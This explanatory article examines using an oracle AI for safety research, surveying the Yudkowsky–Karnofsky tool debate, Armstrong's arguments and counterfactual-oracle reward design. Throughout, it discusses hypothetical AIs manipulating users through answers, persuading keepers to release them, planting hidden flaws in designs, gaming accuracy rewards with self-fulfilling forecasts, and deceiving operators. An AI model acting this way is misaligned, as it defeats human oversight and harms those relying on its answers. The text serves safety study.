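# Using an Oracle AI to Develop Safety Theory, Design Safe AI and Test AI Designs

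## What an oracle AI is and what safety work it would do

An oracle AI, or oracle for short, is an artificial intelligence that affects the world only by answering questions. People decide whether and how to act on its answers. *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the web forum where much of the debate took place, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Narrow oracles are common. Grace's *Superintelligence 15* (2014), part of a reading guide to Bostrom's book, includes his example of a pocket calculator. The safety literature is about much more powerful oracles, which would answer questions on any subject better than the best human experts.

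Since about 2008, several writers have discussed the oracle route, which is to build an oracle AI before any powerful AI that acts on its own, and ask the oracle how to make such AI safe. Critics reply that building an oracle fit to answer these questions would require having already solved the safety problem.

### Friendly AI and friendliness theory

A friendly AI is one whose goals reliably keep it from harming people, even when it is far more capable than they are. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Friendliness theory would explain which goals or what internal structure make an AI friendly, and why. The nearest term today is alignment theory, where alignment means the match between what an AI pursues and what its makers or users intend. Much of the theory has yet to be worked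 out, which is why someone might ask an AI to develop it.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dreams of Friendliness*, uses a deliberately crude example to show why a capable AI's goals matter. Suppose a designer rewards an AI whenever people smile, reasoning that happy people smile. With enough power, the AI could collect its reward by wiring human faces into permanent smiles. If the goal is instead a high total on some happiness counter, the AI could build swarms of tiny agents with their counters set to large numbers. If the goal is a contented species, it could kill all humans and replace them with a life form that is content to live in a jar.

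Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence looks for methods of reaching its goal that its designers never considered, and that the boundaries people draw around moral categories do not match any that a machine would need to predict the world. Pursuing a few human values very hard can also destroy all the others. A weak program with the same bad goal would be a nuisance at most, because it could neither find nor use the destructive methods.

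None of this requires malice. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, points out that humans have killed off many species as a side effect of doing other things. His remark appears in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), the published record of a phone call and emails between him and Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell.

An AI whose goal is to answer questions can still be dangerous, because computing power and raw materials help with almost any goal, including having correct beliefs. In the extreme case that LessWrong describes, a question-answering AI turns all the matter outside its box into computer hardware to answer better, and kills everyone in the process. Such a machine would no longer be an oracle by the definition above, but people trying to build an oracle could build one by mistake.

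### The same request to an oracle, a genie, a sovereign, a tool and an agent

Bostrom sorts advanced AIs into "castes". Suppose a health ministry wants to rid a river delta of malaria.

Suppose a health ministry wants to end malaria in a delta. It asks an oracle how to do this and gets back a document that lists which districts to treat first, which drugs to buy, and what the campaign would cost. Nothing changes in the delta until officials act on the document. A genie is an AI that carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. Told to end malaria in the delta, it orders the bed nets, hires the spraying crews, and stops when the job is over. Much depends on whether it follows the ministry's intention or the literal words, because removing everyone from the delta would also end malaria there. A sovereign acts on its own in pursuit of long-range objectives. The ministry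 might once have set it to improve the nation's health, and it decides for itself whether to tackle malaria first, then carries on for decades.

Karnofsky drew a different line, between tools and agents, and he drew it inside the program. In the pseudocode he emailed to Tallinn in 2011, the system takes a fixed body of data $D$ and a list of possible actions, predicts the outcome $f(a, D)$ of each action $a$, scores the outcomes with a function $U$ built from the user's request, and keeps the best:

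$$A^* = \arg\max_a \, U(f(a, D))$$

A tool then displays $A^*$, along with its likely consequences and the runners-up, whereas an agent executes $A^*$. In the delta, a tool would show the ministry a ranking of eradication plans by predicted cases, and an agent would start carrying out the top plan. The model for the tool is Google Maps, which scores routes and displays the best one but does not drive the car. Karnofsky (2012), in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, argued that describing such a program as wanting anything is a category error, and that there is therefore no reason to expect it to trick its user.

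The boundaries between these kinds are not sharp. Tallinn asked Karnofsky whether it would be fairly trivial to turn the tool into a genie or a sovereign by adding a main loop that keeps querying the predictor and acts on the answers. Karnofsky replied, "Probably though not definitely." Tallinn gave the example of a short master program that repeatedly asks an oracle which data packets to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then sends them. The oracle still only answers questions, but together with the loop it forms a very dangerous agent. So whether something is an oracle depends on the whole arrangement, including who or what receives the answers.

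According to Grace's summary, Bostrom accepts that each caste of AI, such as oracles and genies, could more or less emulate the others, and he treats them as different approaches to keeping control. For example, a genie behind strong physical barriers has little advantage over an oracle, because its owners might as well deny it access to the physical world and ask it for blueprints. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia with many articles on AI safety, classifies oracles as genies whose single task is to answer questions.

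The definition of an oracle restricts a system's outputs but not its internal workings. An oracle can be a tool in Karnofsky's sense, with no goal, or an agent whose only available action is to answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe the second kind in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. They expect most oracles of this kind to have a motive to manipulate their users through the content of their answers, because influencing users is a way to influence the world.

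### The boxed AI and the AI that only aims to answer

Early debates often went wrong because people used "oracle" for two different machines. In 2012, Karnofsky distinguished both from the tool he was proposing. He complained that the discussions he had seen pictured an unfriendly AI in a box, a system with its own goal that humans hope to control by force. The box is a set of physical and informational barriers, and the usual worry is that the AI will persuade its keepers to open it. The other machine is an AI whose designers have carefully given it the goal of answering helpfully, a goal he thought was probably as hard to construct as friendliness.

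The term was used in both senses. According to Arbital, people sometimes treat the study of oracles as the study of boxed oracles only. Luke Muehlhauser, then director of the Singularity Institute, based his taxonomy on the AI's goal instead. In LessWrong's summary, a true oracular AI is one whose motivation is to give the information people ask for and nothing more. Muehlhauser put question-answering systems without goals in a separate category and divided them into advisors, which work out what people ought to do, question-answerers, which take a question together with data, and predictors, which take data and return probabilities for what data will come next. A predictor would be awkward to use for AI safety work, because anyone who wants a theory from it must first turn the request into a forecasting question.

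The confusion matters for the oracle route because the two machines would give people different reasons to believe an answer. If people ask a boxed AI with hostile goals how to build a safe AI, it has good reason to return a design with a hidden flaw. The box can't prevent this, because the AI is allowed to send out answers, so safety depends on people's ability to check the design. If the AI's only goal is accuracy, its answer deserves some trust, but its builders must have stated that goal correctly. Yudkowsky thought this was a big problem in its own right, because "the way the programmers meant them" is not a natural category that a machine could pick out. Designers can also combine the approaches by boxing an oracle that has a carefully chosen goal.

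"Oracle" can also mean something much more modest. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) distinguishes the superintelligent question-answerer from the "domain-specific oracle", a component that a larger system queries for one type of task. Its example is the computer algebra system, software that differentiates, integrates and solves equations.

### Theory, design and testing

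Proposals for putting an oracle to work on AI safety come down to three jobs.

One job for an oracle AI is to produce safety theory. People could ask it, for example, "What must an AI's goals or structure be like for it to stay harmless as it becomes more capable than people, and why?" Karnofsky had this job in mind when he told Tallinn that a "philosopher AI", able to do only philosophy but at a superhuman level, could quickly make the Singularity Institute's existing work moot. A year later he made the same claim about a general AI running as a tool. The oracle would answer with an argument, which people could read and dispute before anybody builds anything.

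Another job for an oracle is to design an AI. In 2008 Yudkowsky gave the sample question "What is the code of an AI that always does the right thing?" as a warning. He called any oracle that could answer it "FAI-complete", meaning that nobody could build it without solving the whole friendly AI problem. More modest versions ask for a limited system with a limited purpose. In either case, once people build the design and switch it on, the oracle's output has become a machine that acts, and they no longer have the reassurance of dealing with a system that only talks.

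The remaining job is to test or judge AI designs that come from elsewhere. For example, people could give the oracle the full design of an AI and ask under what conditions it would deceive the people who run it. Karnofsky expected that a general AI in tool mode would allow safe experimental testing of any goal that somebody might later want to give an agent. The oracle's answer can be as short as a verdict, which is easy to act on but hard to check without supporting reasons.

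Designing a safe AI requires a specification, an exact statement of the property the design should have, and testing a design requires a standard to test against. Both the specification and the standard would have to come from a safety theory, whether the oracle or people supply it.

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom had published most of these ideas by 2012. In section 3.1 of *Thinking Inside the Box*, which Grace took to be the main paper on oracles, they suggest asking an oracle to design a friendly AI simple enough for people to check, to recommend extra precautions, and to certify that less intelligent AIs are safe. The first request is for design work, while the third involves evaluating AIs that someone else designed. The request for precautions comes closest to theory, since choosing precautions requires some account of what could go wrong.

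### From 2008 to 2026

The idea was already old when Yudkowsky argued against it in an essay on 30 August 2008. He wrote that someone proposed an oracle "every now and then", usually adding that it would need no goals. He replied that a system must select good answers, and good ways of finding them, from an enormous space of bad ones, and that this selection is itself a powerful process aimed at a target. In the comments, he said he still re-examined the idea every year or so because Bostrom thought it might be important.

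Karnofsky and Tallinn spoke by phone on 10 May 2011. Dario Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic a decade later, was also on the call, and thought that "friendly" and "unfriendly" would most likely not apply to what actually happened. The emails continued into late June. On 25 May, Tallinn introduced the division of AIs into oracles, genies and sovereigns, which he credited to a book Bostrom was then writing. In a 2012 paper, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom cautiously concluded that oracles are probably safer than AIs that are free to act, and in May of that year Karnofsky published his case for tools. Bostrom's book, *Superintelligence*, was published in 2014. It gave the standard account of the three types and warned that their order of safety is less obvious than it looks.

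Later proposals were closer to systems that people could build. One was the "Scientist AI" that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, which would explain and predict without goals of its own. But most AI systems that do safety research in 2026 are of another kind. In April Anthropic described automated alignment researchers (AARs), AI agents that propose, run and evaluate alignment experiments with little human help and share findings and code with one another. They worked on how to train a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). In August Anthropic reported that its model Claude had autonomously trained other models to do better on public benchmarks for failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

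These systems are agents in Karnofsky's sense, because they execute the plans they come up with. An oracle given the same problem would describe a training method, perhaps with reasons and a predicted result, but would not train anything. The AARs also learned by trying something, measuring it and trying again, while the tool in Karnofsky's pseudocode works from a fixed body of data. Karnofsky told Tallinn that if even a very intelligent machine could not run its own trials, it might fail to improve on human methods of prediction, which evolution had shaped through millions of years of trial and error in the real world. In 2012 he proposed that the tool report what further data it would need and why, and that people collect the data. An oracle could do experimental safety research this way, with human staff running each experiment it proposed, though only as fast as the staff could work.

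## Deciding whether to build an oracle before a friendly AI

The alternative to the oracle route is a direct attempt, in which people work out friendliness theory themselves. The detour through an oracle makes sense only if four things are true:

1. A safe oracle is easier to specify than a safe agent.
2. The oracle can do research that people could not do in the time they have.
3. People can check its answers.
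4. There is time to use the answers before someone else builds a dangerous AI.

Some people still support a version of this plan. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, describes and rejects a proposal to develop an AI that is at least expert-level at AI research, have it solve the alignment problem, and then deploy safe general AI. Supporters hope the research AI will be easier to make safe than a general AI, because its task is narrower and gives attackers fewer openings. The research AI could be an agent rather than an oracle, but the plan needs the same four premises.

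### Whether a safe oracle is easier to specify

Stuart Armstrong argued for the first premise in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, saying that the difference between Hitler and Gandhi matters for a safe AI but not for a safe oracle. He lists groups with conflicting values, including libertarians, communists, Kantians, religious groups and neo-Nazis. To build an autonomous AI that it considered safe, each group would have to give the AI most of its own values, which would differ from everyone else's. But all the groups would want an oracle to stay in its box and answer questions accurately.

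Armstrong turns this into a rough measure of difficulty using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. A full description of what any of these groups values would be very long, while a description of the oracle's task is short. He infers that safe general AI is many orders of magnitude harder than a safe oracle, though he tells readers not to take this too literally.

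An oracle's job is harder to define than it looks. Armstrong himself points out that to write the rule "stay in the box", a programmer would have to define what counts as the oracle, including copies of its code, slightly altered copies, and other programs that behave the same way. "Accurately" would need a similarly careful definition. But Hitler and Gandhi could agree on all these definitions, so a weaker form of the argument survives. However hard it is to define an oracle's job, its builders do not also have to define a good world.

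Critics replied that Hitler and Gandhi would also agree on "obey my commands", which is just as short. Armstrong answered that those words define a genie but not a safe one. A safe genie would have to follow the intention behind a command and extend it sensibly to unusual cases, and he guessed that only a friendly AI could do this.

But questions have intentions behind them too. Suppose a manufacturer asks an oracle how to make paperclips, and it prints the design of a machine that would turn everything, including him, into paperclips. He then asks for a method he would be willing to use, and the oracle prints a similar design that looks innocent enough for him to approve. Both answers are accurate, but to get a good one he has to specify in his question everything he does not want to lose. That is the long description of human values that the oracle's builders had left out.

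How much an oracle's user has to define depends on the question. To ask under what conditions a program would send its operators false reports, the user has to define a false report but not a good future. A user who asks for the code of an AI to run the world does have to define a good future, and Kantians and neo-Nazis would again disagree, because each group would ask for a different AI. Armstrong's argument for building an oracle first is therefore much stronger when the oracle answers narrow questions about safety than when people ask it for a finished friendly AI.

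### Whether it could do the research, and whether people could check it

Karnofsky's confidence in the second premise came from the history of software. He wrote to Tallinn in 2011 that once people understood arithmetic well enough to program it, computers overtook them practically overnight, without having to rewrite their own code. He expected the same to happen if people came to understand prediction. He also expected a machine like this to make the Singularity Institute's work moot. In the earlier phone call that opens Karnofsky and Tallinn, he had compared that work to trying to design Facebook before the internet was in use.

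Yudkowsky doubted that running a human method of prediction on faster hardware would be enough for an oracle to beat humanity at hard problems, and he gave the Rubik's Cube as an example. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a computer algorithm that solves every position in 20 or fewer. They had to work out the deep structure of the puzzle and then write a program that searches in a way no human brain does. Such an oracle would likewise have to do original research and write its own programs. An oracle might still be able to do safety research, but this suggests that one capable of it would be powerful and unfamiliar, and therefore harder to make safe and to check.

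By 2026 AI agents such as Claude could do part of the work, though not in the way an oracle would.

Armstrong's main point about checking was that people are much better at correcting errors than at preventing them. The builders of an autonomous AI have to prevent errors, because a powerful agent with a slightly wrong goal may not let anyone repair it. An oracle gives its users a proposal, and they can look for faults, ask about them and send the proposal back as often as they like before anyone carries it out.

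That only helps if people can recognize a fault. Yudkowsky imagined an oracle that prints a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. Its readers could not tell from the sequence whether the protein would even fold as predicted, but they could make the protein and test it on cells. An AI more capable than its testers could not be tested as safely, so people would have to find the faults in its design by reading and reasoning, with whatever checking methods they can devise.

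### Whether an oracle needs goals

Yudkowsky's first objection in *Dreams of Friendliness* was to the claim that an oracle would need no goals. He argued that finding the few good answers among many bad ones takes powerful optimization, and he measured that power by how small a target it can hit. The goal of answering leads to other goals, such as acquiring information and improving the system's own code.

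He thought people overlook this because answering feels effortless. Someone who glances at a watch and says "7:30" does not notice wanting anything. But the answer depends on a complicated brain, a watch that somebody designed and the speaker bought, and the skill of turning one's head, which the speaker learned while crawling as an infant.

Karnofsky found the argument vague. In 2012 he pointed out that ordinary software also hits small targets while remaining a tool. A route planner, for example, picks one good route out of a vast number without seizing more computers to find a better one.

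A program can search for a good answer, or it can search for actions that would put it in a position to answer better. Yudkowsky's argument establishes that every oracle does a lot of the first kind of search, but it supports his conclusion about danger only if the oracle also does the second, by considering actions in the world or taking account of how its answers will affect people. Tallinn's test, which brings out this difference, is to ask the designer what the oracle would do with a really hard question, such as whether P equals NP (roughly, whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check), and what mechanism guarantees that the attempt has no harmful side effects. If the program has fixed data, fixed hardware and a time limit, the designer can reply that it will run out of time and print nothing useful. Replying is much harder if the oracle may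 gather data and improve itself.

A reader asked Yudkowsky whether making the first friendly AI an oracle would be a worthwhile extra precaution, or whether it would add very little to the safety that the theory already provided. Yudkowsky, who never claimed that an oracle was impossible, replied that the proper name was "Friendly Oracle AI", because the builders would still have to do all of the theoretical work.

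### FAI-complete questions

Computer scientists call a problem AI-complete if solving it would take a full human-level AI. Yudkowsky adapts this term in his second objection, which is that an oracle able to give the code of an AI that always does the right thing is FAI-complete. To produce that code, the oracle must know what "right" covers, including in situations that no human has considered, and how to write a program that acts accordingly. Yudkowsky added that such an oracle would hardly need anyone to question it, because it would know what people ought to ask, so its builders might as well let it act directly on its understanding of "should".

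In 2012 he said the same of Karnofsky's "philosopher AI", which anyone could ask what AI to build. He contrasted it with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose programmers did not know the winning moves but understood exactly what work the program had to do to find them. Nobody understands philosophy in this way, and it was not at all clear to him how anyone could write an algorithm that we could know would solve a hard philosophical puzzle without already having the answer. He did not call it impossible, since human philosophers make progress.

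The objection treats knowing what people mean and caring about it as the same thing. An AI could know what people mean by "the right thing" without having that as its goal, just as a swindler may know exactly what his victim wants without caring about it. An oracle needs this knowledge to answer, but a friendly AI also needs the goal. So people could build an oracle that could answer Yudkowsky's question without knowing how to give an AI good goals.

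This answers the objection to the oracle route as he stated it, but knowing what people want would not by itself make an indifferent oracle tell them. The oracle must at least aim to give a true answer to the question that people meant to ask. Armstrong thought this aim was far simpler than friendliness, while Yudkowsky thought it involved most of the same difficulties.

An oracle that fully cares about people would be safe to question, but there would be little reason to question it, because a design for a friendly oracle would probably yield a friendly AI directly, as Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom conceded in their 2012 paper. Armstrong similarly writes in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* that complete control of an oracle's motives would amount to a friendly AI, but he adds that even partial control helps when combined with a box and other precautions. Building an oracle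 first is therefore an option for people who can make an AI safe enough to question under guard but not safe enough to release.

Yudkowsky's example also asks for the whole solution at once. Researchers could instead ask whether a proof has a gap, what follows from a proposed definition of deception, or which of two training methods is more likely to fail and why. His argument rules this out only if every useful question of this sort is also FAI-complete, and he gives no reason to think so. He did warn that clever proposals for getting around the friendly AI problem tend to run into it again in a later step. Here that step would be judging whether the partial answers add up to a safe design, which does require something like the whole theory. But researchers could use the oracle's answers to develop that theory as they went.

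Language models have since settled part of the matter by showing that understanding Yudkowsky's question is not FAI-complete. Anyone can ask one the question in English and get a sensible discussion of what "the right thing" might mean, where moral views conflict, and why nobody knows how to write such code. The developers did not have to solve ethics first, because the models learned how people use moral words from an enormous amount of text.

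Answering the question may still be hard. A model can explain why the code is hard to write without having written it. If a later model does produce a design, people will want to know whether the design is right and whether it is the best answer the model had. They can't judge either from its good grasp of English. The remaining objection is about trusting and checking the model's answers, and it is as serious as it was in 2008.

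### Karnofsky's tool and Yudkowsky's reply

Karnofsky hoped to avoid both objections with an AI that had no goals to get wrong. In *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he argued that this should be the default picture of advanced AI, because practically all software can run as a tool. Even Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could display its top answers with a score for each. He also thought, without high confidence, that intelligence involves listing possible actions and scoring them before carrying any out. If so, programmers can write the code that lists and scores actions and leave out the code that carries them out.

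He had heard the reply that a very powerful AI will come from a program that rewrites itself, and will therefore be an agent. He answered that a self-improvement process could stop after a fixed number of rounds and produce a new tool.

Yudkowsky responded later in 2012, in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He renamed the proposal a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle" and said it had to do four things that nobody knew how to build: understand what the user wants, predict the consequences of actions, find a good plan without checking every possible one, and explain the plan to the user. Karnofsky's pseudocode loops over all possible actions, but even Google Maps does not check every route. Any real planner takes shortcuts, so the plan it finds depends on those shortcuts as well as on the user's wishes.

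Yudkowsky argued that a program's explanations of its plans can be dangerous, though Karnofsky had treated them as a harmless display. Deep Blue's full reason for recommending a pawn move, Yudkowsky wrote, is a tree of billions of move sequences. An explanation that a person can use must leave out nearly all of this, so the program needs some rule for choosing what to show. A rule that favors plans whose predicted results the user will understand correctly can still lead to harm. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program prints that he will certainly die of it soon. He despairs and kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost, as the program had predicted. If the rule instead favors good outcomes, the program may print falsehoods that lead to them. If the rule favors happy users, the program may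 persuade them to take drugs.

Karnofsky's answer was to take the choice away from the optimizer. He asked readers to suppose that someone had found an efficient approximation to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. A program would compute the best policy and print it with a fixed routine that has no goal. People would question the program about the policy's effects, adjust the program until the policy looked safe, and then carry out the policy by other means. After enough successes, they could automate more. He claimed that this would work better than developing friendliness theory in advance, because people would learn from experiments.

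Yudkowsky replied that AIXI could not fill this role. Its goal is a function of the signals it receives, so nobody can ask it to bring about anything in the outside world, and its internal models have no labels that a person could read. A fixed display routine would also have to know which effects people care about, because every action has far too many effects to list. For example, if two plans both get his grandmother out of a burning house but one destroys her music collection, the routine should report that difference.

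Karnofsky said that software developers had repeatedly dealt with such problems, and that Google Maps makes its predictions understandable to people who could never follow its calculations. Yudkowsky thought Google Maps was far too simple to be a useful comparison. He suggested looking at the program that won the Netflix Prize, a contest in predicting film ratings. It blended 107 algorithms, and he expected anyone to struggle to explain why it recommended a film. He did plan to keep parts of an AI understandable to its programmers, which he guessed might be 30% of the total difficulty. Karnofsky asked for cases in which proving software safe in advance had worked better than building and inspecting it. A reader suggested cryptographic libraries and the space shuttle's navigation software.

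In hindsight, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky were each right about something. Language models are good at inferring what a user wants, and they can infer without being told that a grandmother would miss her records. This removes much of the difficulty Yudkowsky saw in the first of his four parts and some of the difficulty he saw in the last. Developers have also proceeded much as Karnofsky expected, by building, testing and adjusting models. But the models are even harder to inspect than the Netflix program, and Karnofsky had expected a transparent view of the AI's reasoning to be a main benefit of tools.

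Karnofsky and Yudkowsky were also closer on safety than the exchange suggests. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky's full 2012 critique, Yudkowsky wrote that getting the mathematics right for a tool is not much easier than for an agent, but added that he did not mean to completely deny that tools might be safer.

### Other builders

A perfectly safe oracle does nothing by itself to stop someone else from building a dangerous agent. A commenter made this point to Yudkowsky in 2008, arguing that an AI that only gives advice works at the speed of the humans who act on it, so its cautious owners might be overrun by a less cautious group's army of robots. Another commenter, replying to Karnofsky in 2012, imagined the year 2080, when a student with $200 worth of computing power could build an agent in a week and a gentleman's agreement not to do so would offer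 little reassurance.

Karnofsky replied that a programmer who releases an agent to gain power is ignoring ordinary caution, and that there is no reason to expect such a person to slow down for friendliness theory either. In his view, the remedy would be security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This is a fair point, since a published theory does not restrain reckless people any more than an oracle does. But some supporters of trying to build a friendly AI directly wanted one because it could act to defend people against a dangerous AI, while an oracle could only advise people on how to defend themselves.

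Tallinn worried that if several groups each had a powerful tool, they would be under enormous pressure to make it more powerful, to cut the time it spends waiting for humans, and to sabotage one another. Karnofsky agreed, but thought this situation was unlikely to last, because whoever switched on the first such machine could ask it for superweapons, and a lead of a day might be decisive. On this view, the oracle's owners have time to use its answers because they can stop everyone else. But the outcome then depends on who the owners are, since an accurate oracle will help a tyrant as readily as anyone else. Later discussions sometimes assumed a temporary monopoly and asked whether a project that had the world's only oracle for six months could use it to avert disaster.

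Steve Byrnes's *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* (2019) gave a reply that does not depend on a monopoly. The essayist Gwern Branwen had argued that people will always have an economic reason to build agents, because agents will do more than oracles, and do it better and faster. Byrnes replied that every safe design has this problem, since a restrained agent will also be less effective than an unrestrained one. People will eventually have to agree not to build the most dangerous systems, and he thought the agreement would be easier to reach and enforce at the oracle stage. A rule that advanced AIs may only put pixels on a screen is simple, and outside auditors might be able to verify it. Nobody knows how to write an equally clear rule about how much impact an agent may have. He also expected that a rogue employee would find it somewhat harder to turn an oracle into an unrestrained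 agent than to remove the restraints from a safe one. If the oracle was too weak, people could ask it how to build a better oracle or a safe agent.

Byrnes assumed in his post that someone had already built an honest oracle. In 2022 he added a note that the post had some errors and no longer reflected his thinking. His readers doubted that the rule would hold. In fields such as high-frequency trading, keeping a human in the loop costs money because humans are slow. A company or government that has profited from every upgrade will argue that the next one is still narrow AI and needs no new restrictions.

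The time premise looks weaker in 2026 than it did in 2012. Wiblin (2026), an interview with Yoshua Bengio about his Scientist AI, reports critics' worry that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter, because the most advanced systems are improving so fast and cost so much to match. The leading companies are also trying to have AI design its own successors as soon as possible. Capable agents are already in wide use, so an oracle can no longer come before them. It could still come before agents that nobody can control, but its builders would have to catch up with companies that are still advancing.

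### An illustrative calculation

The oracle route needs all four premises to be true, so its chance of success is the product of their probabilities, each estimated assuming the earlier ones are true. The numbers here are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

| Step | Assumed chance | Chance for the whole route if this step gains 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| The builders make a safe oracle | 70% | 9.6% |
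| It can do the research | 60% | 9.8% |
| People can tell its good answers from its bad ones | 50% | 10.1% |
| They build a friendly AI from the answers in time | 40% | 10.5% |

$$0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.084$$

So the oracle route succeeds 8.4% of the time, even though most of its steps have at least a 50% chance of working. If people have a 20% chance of solving the friendly AI problem without an oracle, and a 30% chance of finishing in time when they do solve it, the direct attempt succeeds 6% of the time. The oracle route is then slightly better.

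Finishing in time is the least likely step, so it has the most room for improvement, as the last column shows. If building the oracle takes so long that the chance of finishing in time drops from 40% to below about 29%, the direct attempt becomes the better choice, even if every other number stays the same.

Yudkowsky's second objection is that nobody can build a suitable oracle without first solving the whole friendly AI problem. If he is right, the oracle route includes the entire direct attempt plus some extra steps, so its chance of success cannot be higher than 6%. The 70% and 60% figures in the table are based on the assumption that he is wrong.

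Some failures are worse than others. If the oracle is safe but too weak, which happens 28% of the time with these numbers, its builders have lost time but can still try the direct route. If people reject a good answer, they also lose time. If they accept a bad one and build it, they may not get another try. A group that mainly wants to avoid disaster should therefore worry more about checking than it would based on the table alone.

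Improving the odds of one step can also lower the odds of others, because a more capable oracle is harder to keep safe and harder to check. Suppose its builders make it more capable, raising the chance that it can do the research from 60% to 80% but lowering the chances for safety and for checking by 10 percentage points each. The route's chance of success then falls from 8.4% to 7.7%.

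## Giving the oracle the goal of answering and nothing more

Armstrong argues for building an oracle first, and his case depends on the oracle having the simple goal of answering accurately. To train an AI toward that goal, its builders have to turn the goal into a reward, a rule that scores every answer. Several obvious ways of writing the rule would teach the oracle to mislead its readers, or to change the world so that its answers came true.

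### Accurate answers that people can read

Suppose a laboratory's staff ask an oracle when a new AI model would send them false reports. A complete answer would list every input that leads to a false report and would be too long to read. The answer "Mostly when it has missed a deadline" is readable, but it leaves out exceptions, one of which may be the case that matters. A reward for accuracy alone favors the unreadable list. To get the short answer, the builders have to decide how much accuracy the oracle may give up for clarity, and the right balance depends on what the readers need to know.

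They could score the readers' understanding instead of the text. The staff would read the answer and then take a quiz about the model, and the oracle would get a higher reward if they did well. But this rewards the oracle for influencing people's beliefs. If the true risk of a false report is 20%, and the oracle has learned that the manager always halves the risk estimates she gets, it would be rewarded for answering "40%", because she would then believe the correct figure.

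Companies that train chatbots reward answers that human raters like, which is an even looser rule. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) attributes some of the unintended goal-seeking in current models to this practice, because it selects answers by their effect on the reader.

One way to avoid the trade-off is to make the answer very small, such as a single number or a choice from a list. People then have to write the statement that the number refers to, so they become responsible for making it clear.

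### Forecasts that make themselves true

Even a single number can change what it describes. Armstrong and O’Rourke use a toy economy in which investors and customers respond to an oracle's profit forecasts. If a company would have earned $b$ without a forecast, and the oracle forecasts $o$, the company actually earns

$$0.7b + 0.6o$$

Take a company that would have earned 6. If the oracle forecasts 6, it is wrong, because the company goes on to earn 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. An oracle rewarded for being right would look for a forecast that comes true after people have read it:

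$$o = 0.7 \times 6 + 0.6o, \quad \text{so} \quad o = \frac{4.2}{0.4} = 10.5$$

The company then earns 10.5, and the oracle gets full marks. But the forecast itself raised the profit by 75%, so investors learn little from it about how good the company was to begin with.

Sometimes more than one forecast would prove accurate if the oracle gave it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that funders ask an oracle for the chance that a safety research program will succeed. If they hear 60%, they pay for the program, and its chance is 60%. If they hear 1%, they withdraw their money, and its chance falls to 1%. A common scoring rule counts success as 1 and failure as 0, and penalizes the squared error. The 60% forecast then has an average penalty of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, while the 1% forecast has an average penalty of 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01. The oracle scores better by giving the forecast that makes the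 program lose its funding, because a nearly certain failure is easier to predict than a likely success.

A warning can also prevent the event it predicts. If an oracle gives an 80% chance that a new AI will deceive its operators, they may cancel the launch. The AI then deceives nobody, and the forecast looks wrong. If the oracle gives a low figure, they go ahead, and the AI probably does deceive them. No figure matches the outcome it leads to, and an oracle rewarded for accuracy gets no credit for the warning, even though that is the most useful answer.

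The incentives get worse if the oracle's score is summed over many years of answers. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, point out that an AI maximizing its long-term accuracy might score better by making the world more predictable.

### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's first solution is a counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. They assume the worst about it. It is arbitrarily intelligent, it maximizes its reward, and at least one of the messages it could print would lead somebody to release it. A consultation goes like this:

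1. People choose a quantity $F$ whose true value will come out later, such as a company's profit in three months' time, and the oracle gives its forecast $o$.
2. A random device decides whether to hide the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure, $E$.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the forecast.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the forecast. An automatic system stores it, waits for the true value of $F$, and gives the oracle its score.

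The reward is

$$R = I_E \cdot S(F, o)$$

where $I_E$ is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. $S$ is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the true average of $F$. A simple example is $-(F - o)^2$. With this rule, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = -P(E)\left[\operatorname{Var}(F \mid E) + \left(o - \mathbb{E}[F \mid E]\right)^2\right]$$

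The oracle cannot control $P(E)$, the probability of an erasure. It also cannot control how $F$ turns out after an erasure, because nobody has seen the forecast. It can change only the last term, which is zero when $o$ equals the average value of $F$ in a world where nobody reads the forecast. Making erasures rarer shrinks all the rewards but does not change which answer is best.

Suppose the chance of an erasure is 1%, and the question is about the company that would earn 6 on its own.

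| Forecast | Nobody reads it (1%) | People read it (99%) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Profit 6, reward 0 | Profit 7.8, reward 0 | 0 |
| 10.5 | Profit 6, reward −20.25 | Profit 10.5, reward 0 | −0.2025 |

The oracle does best by forecasting 6, even though this will be too low in the 99% of cases where people read the forecast. It gains nothing by printing a message to persuade people to release it, because the reward is already fixed at zero if people read the message, and the message scores as a bad forecast if an erasure hides it.

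In 1,000 such consultations, people would read about 990 forecasts and the automatic system would score about 10. The first 100 consultations would have a 37% chance of including no erasure. An oracle that learns from its rewards would therefore learn slowly, unless its builders made erasures much more common during training, when they don't need the answers.

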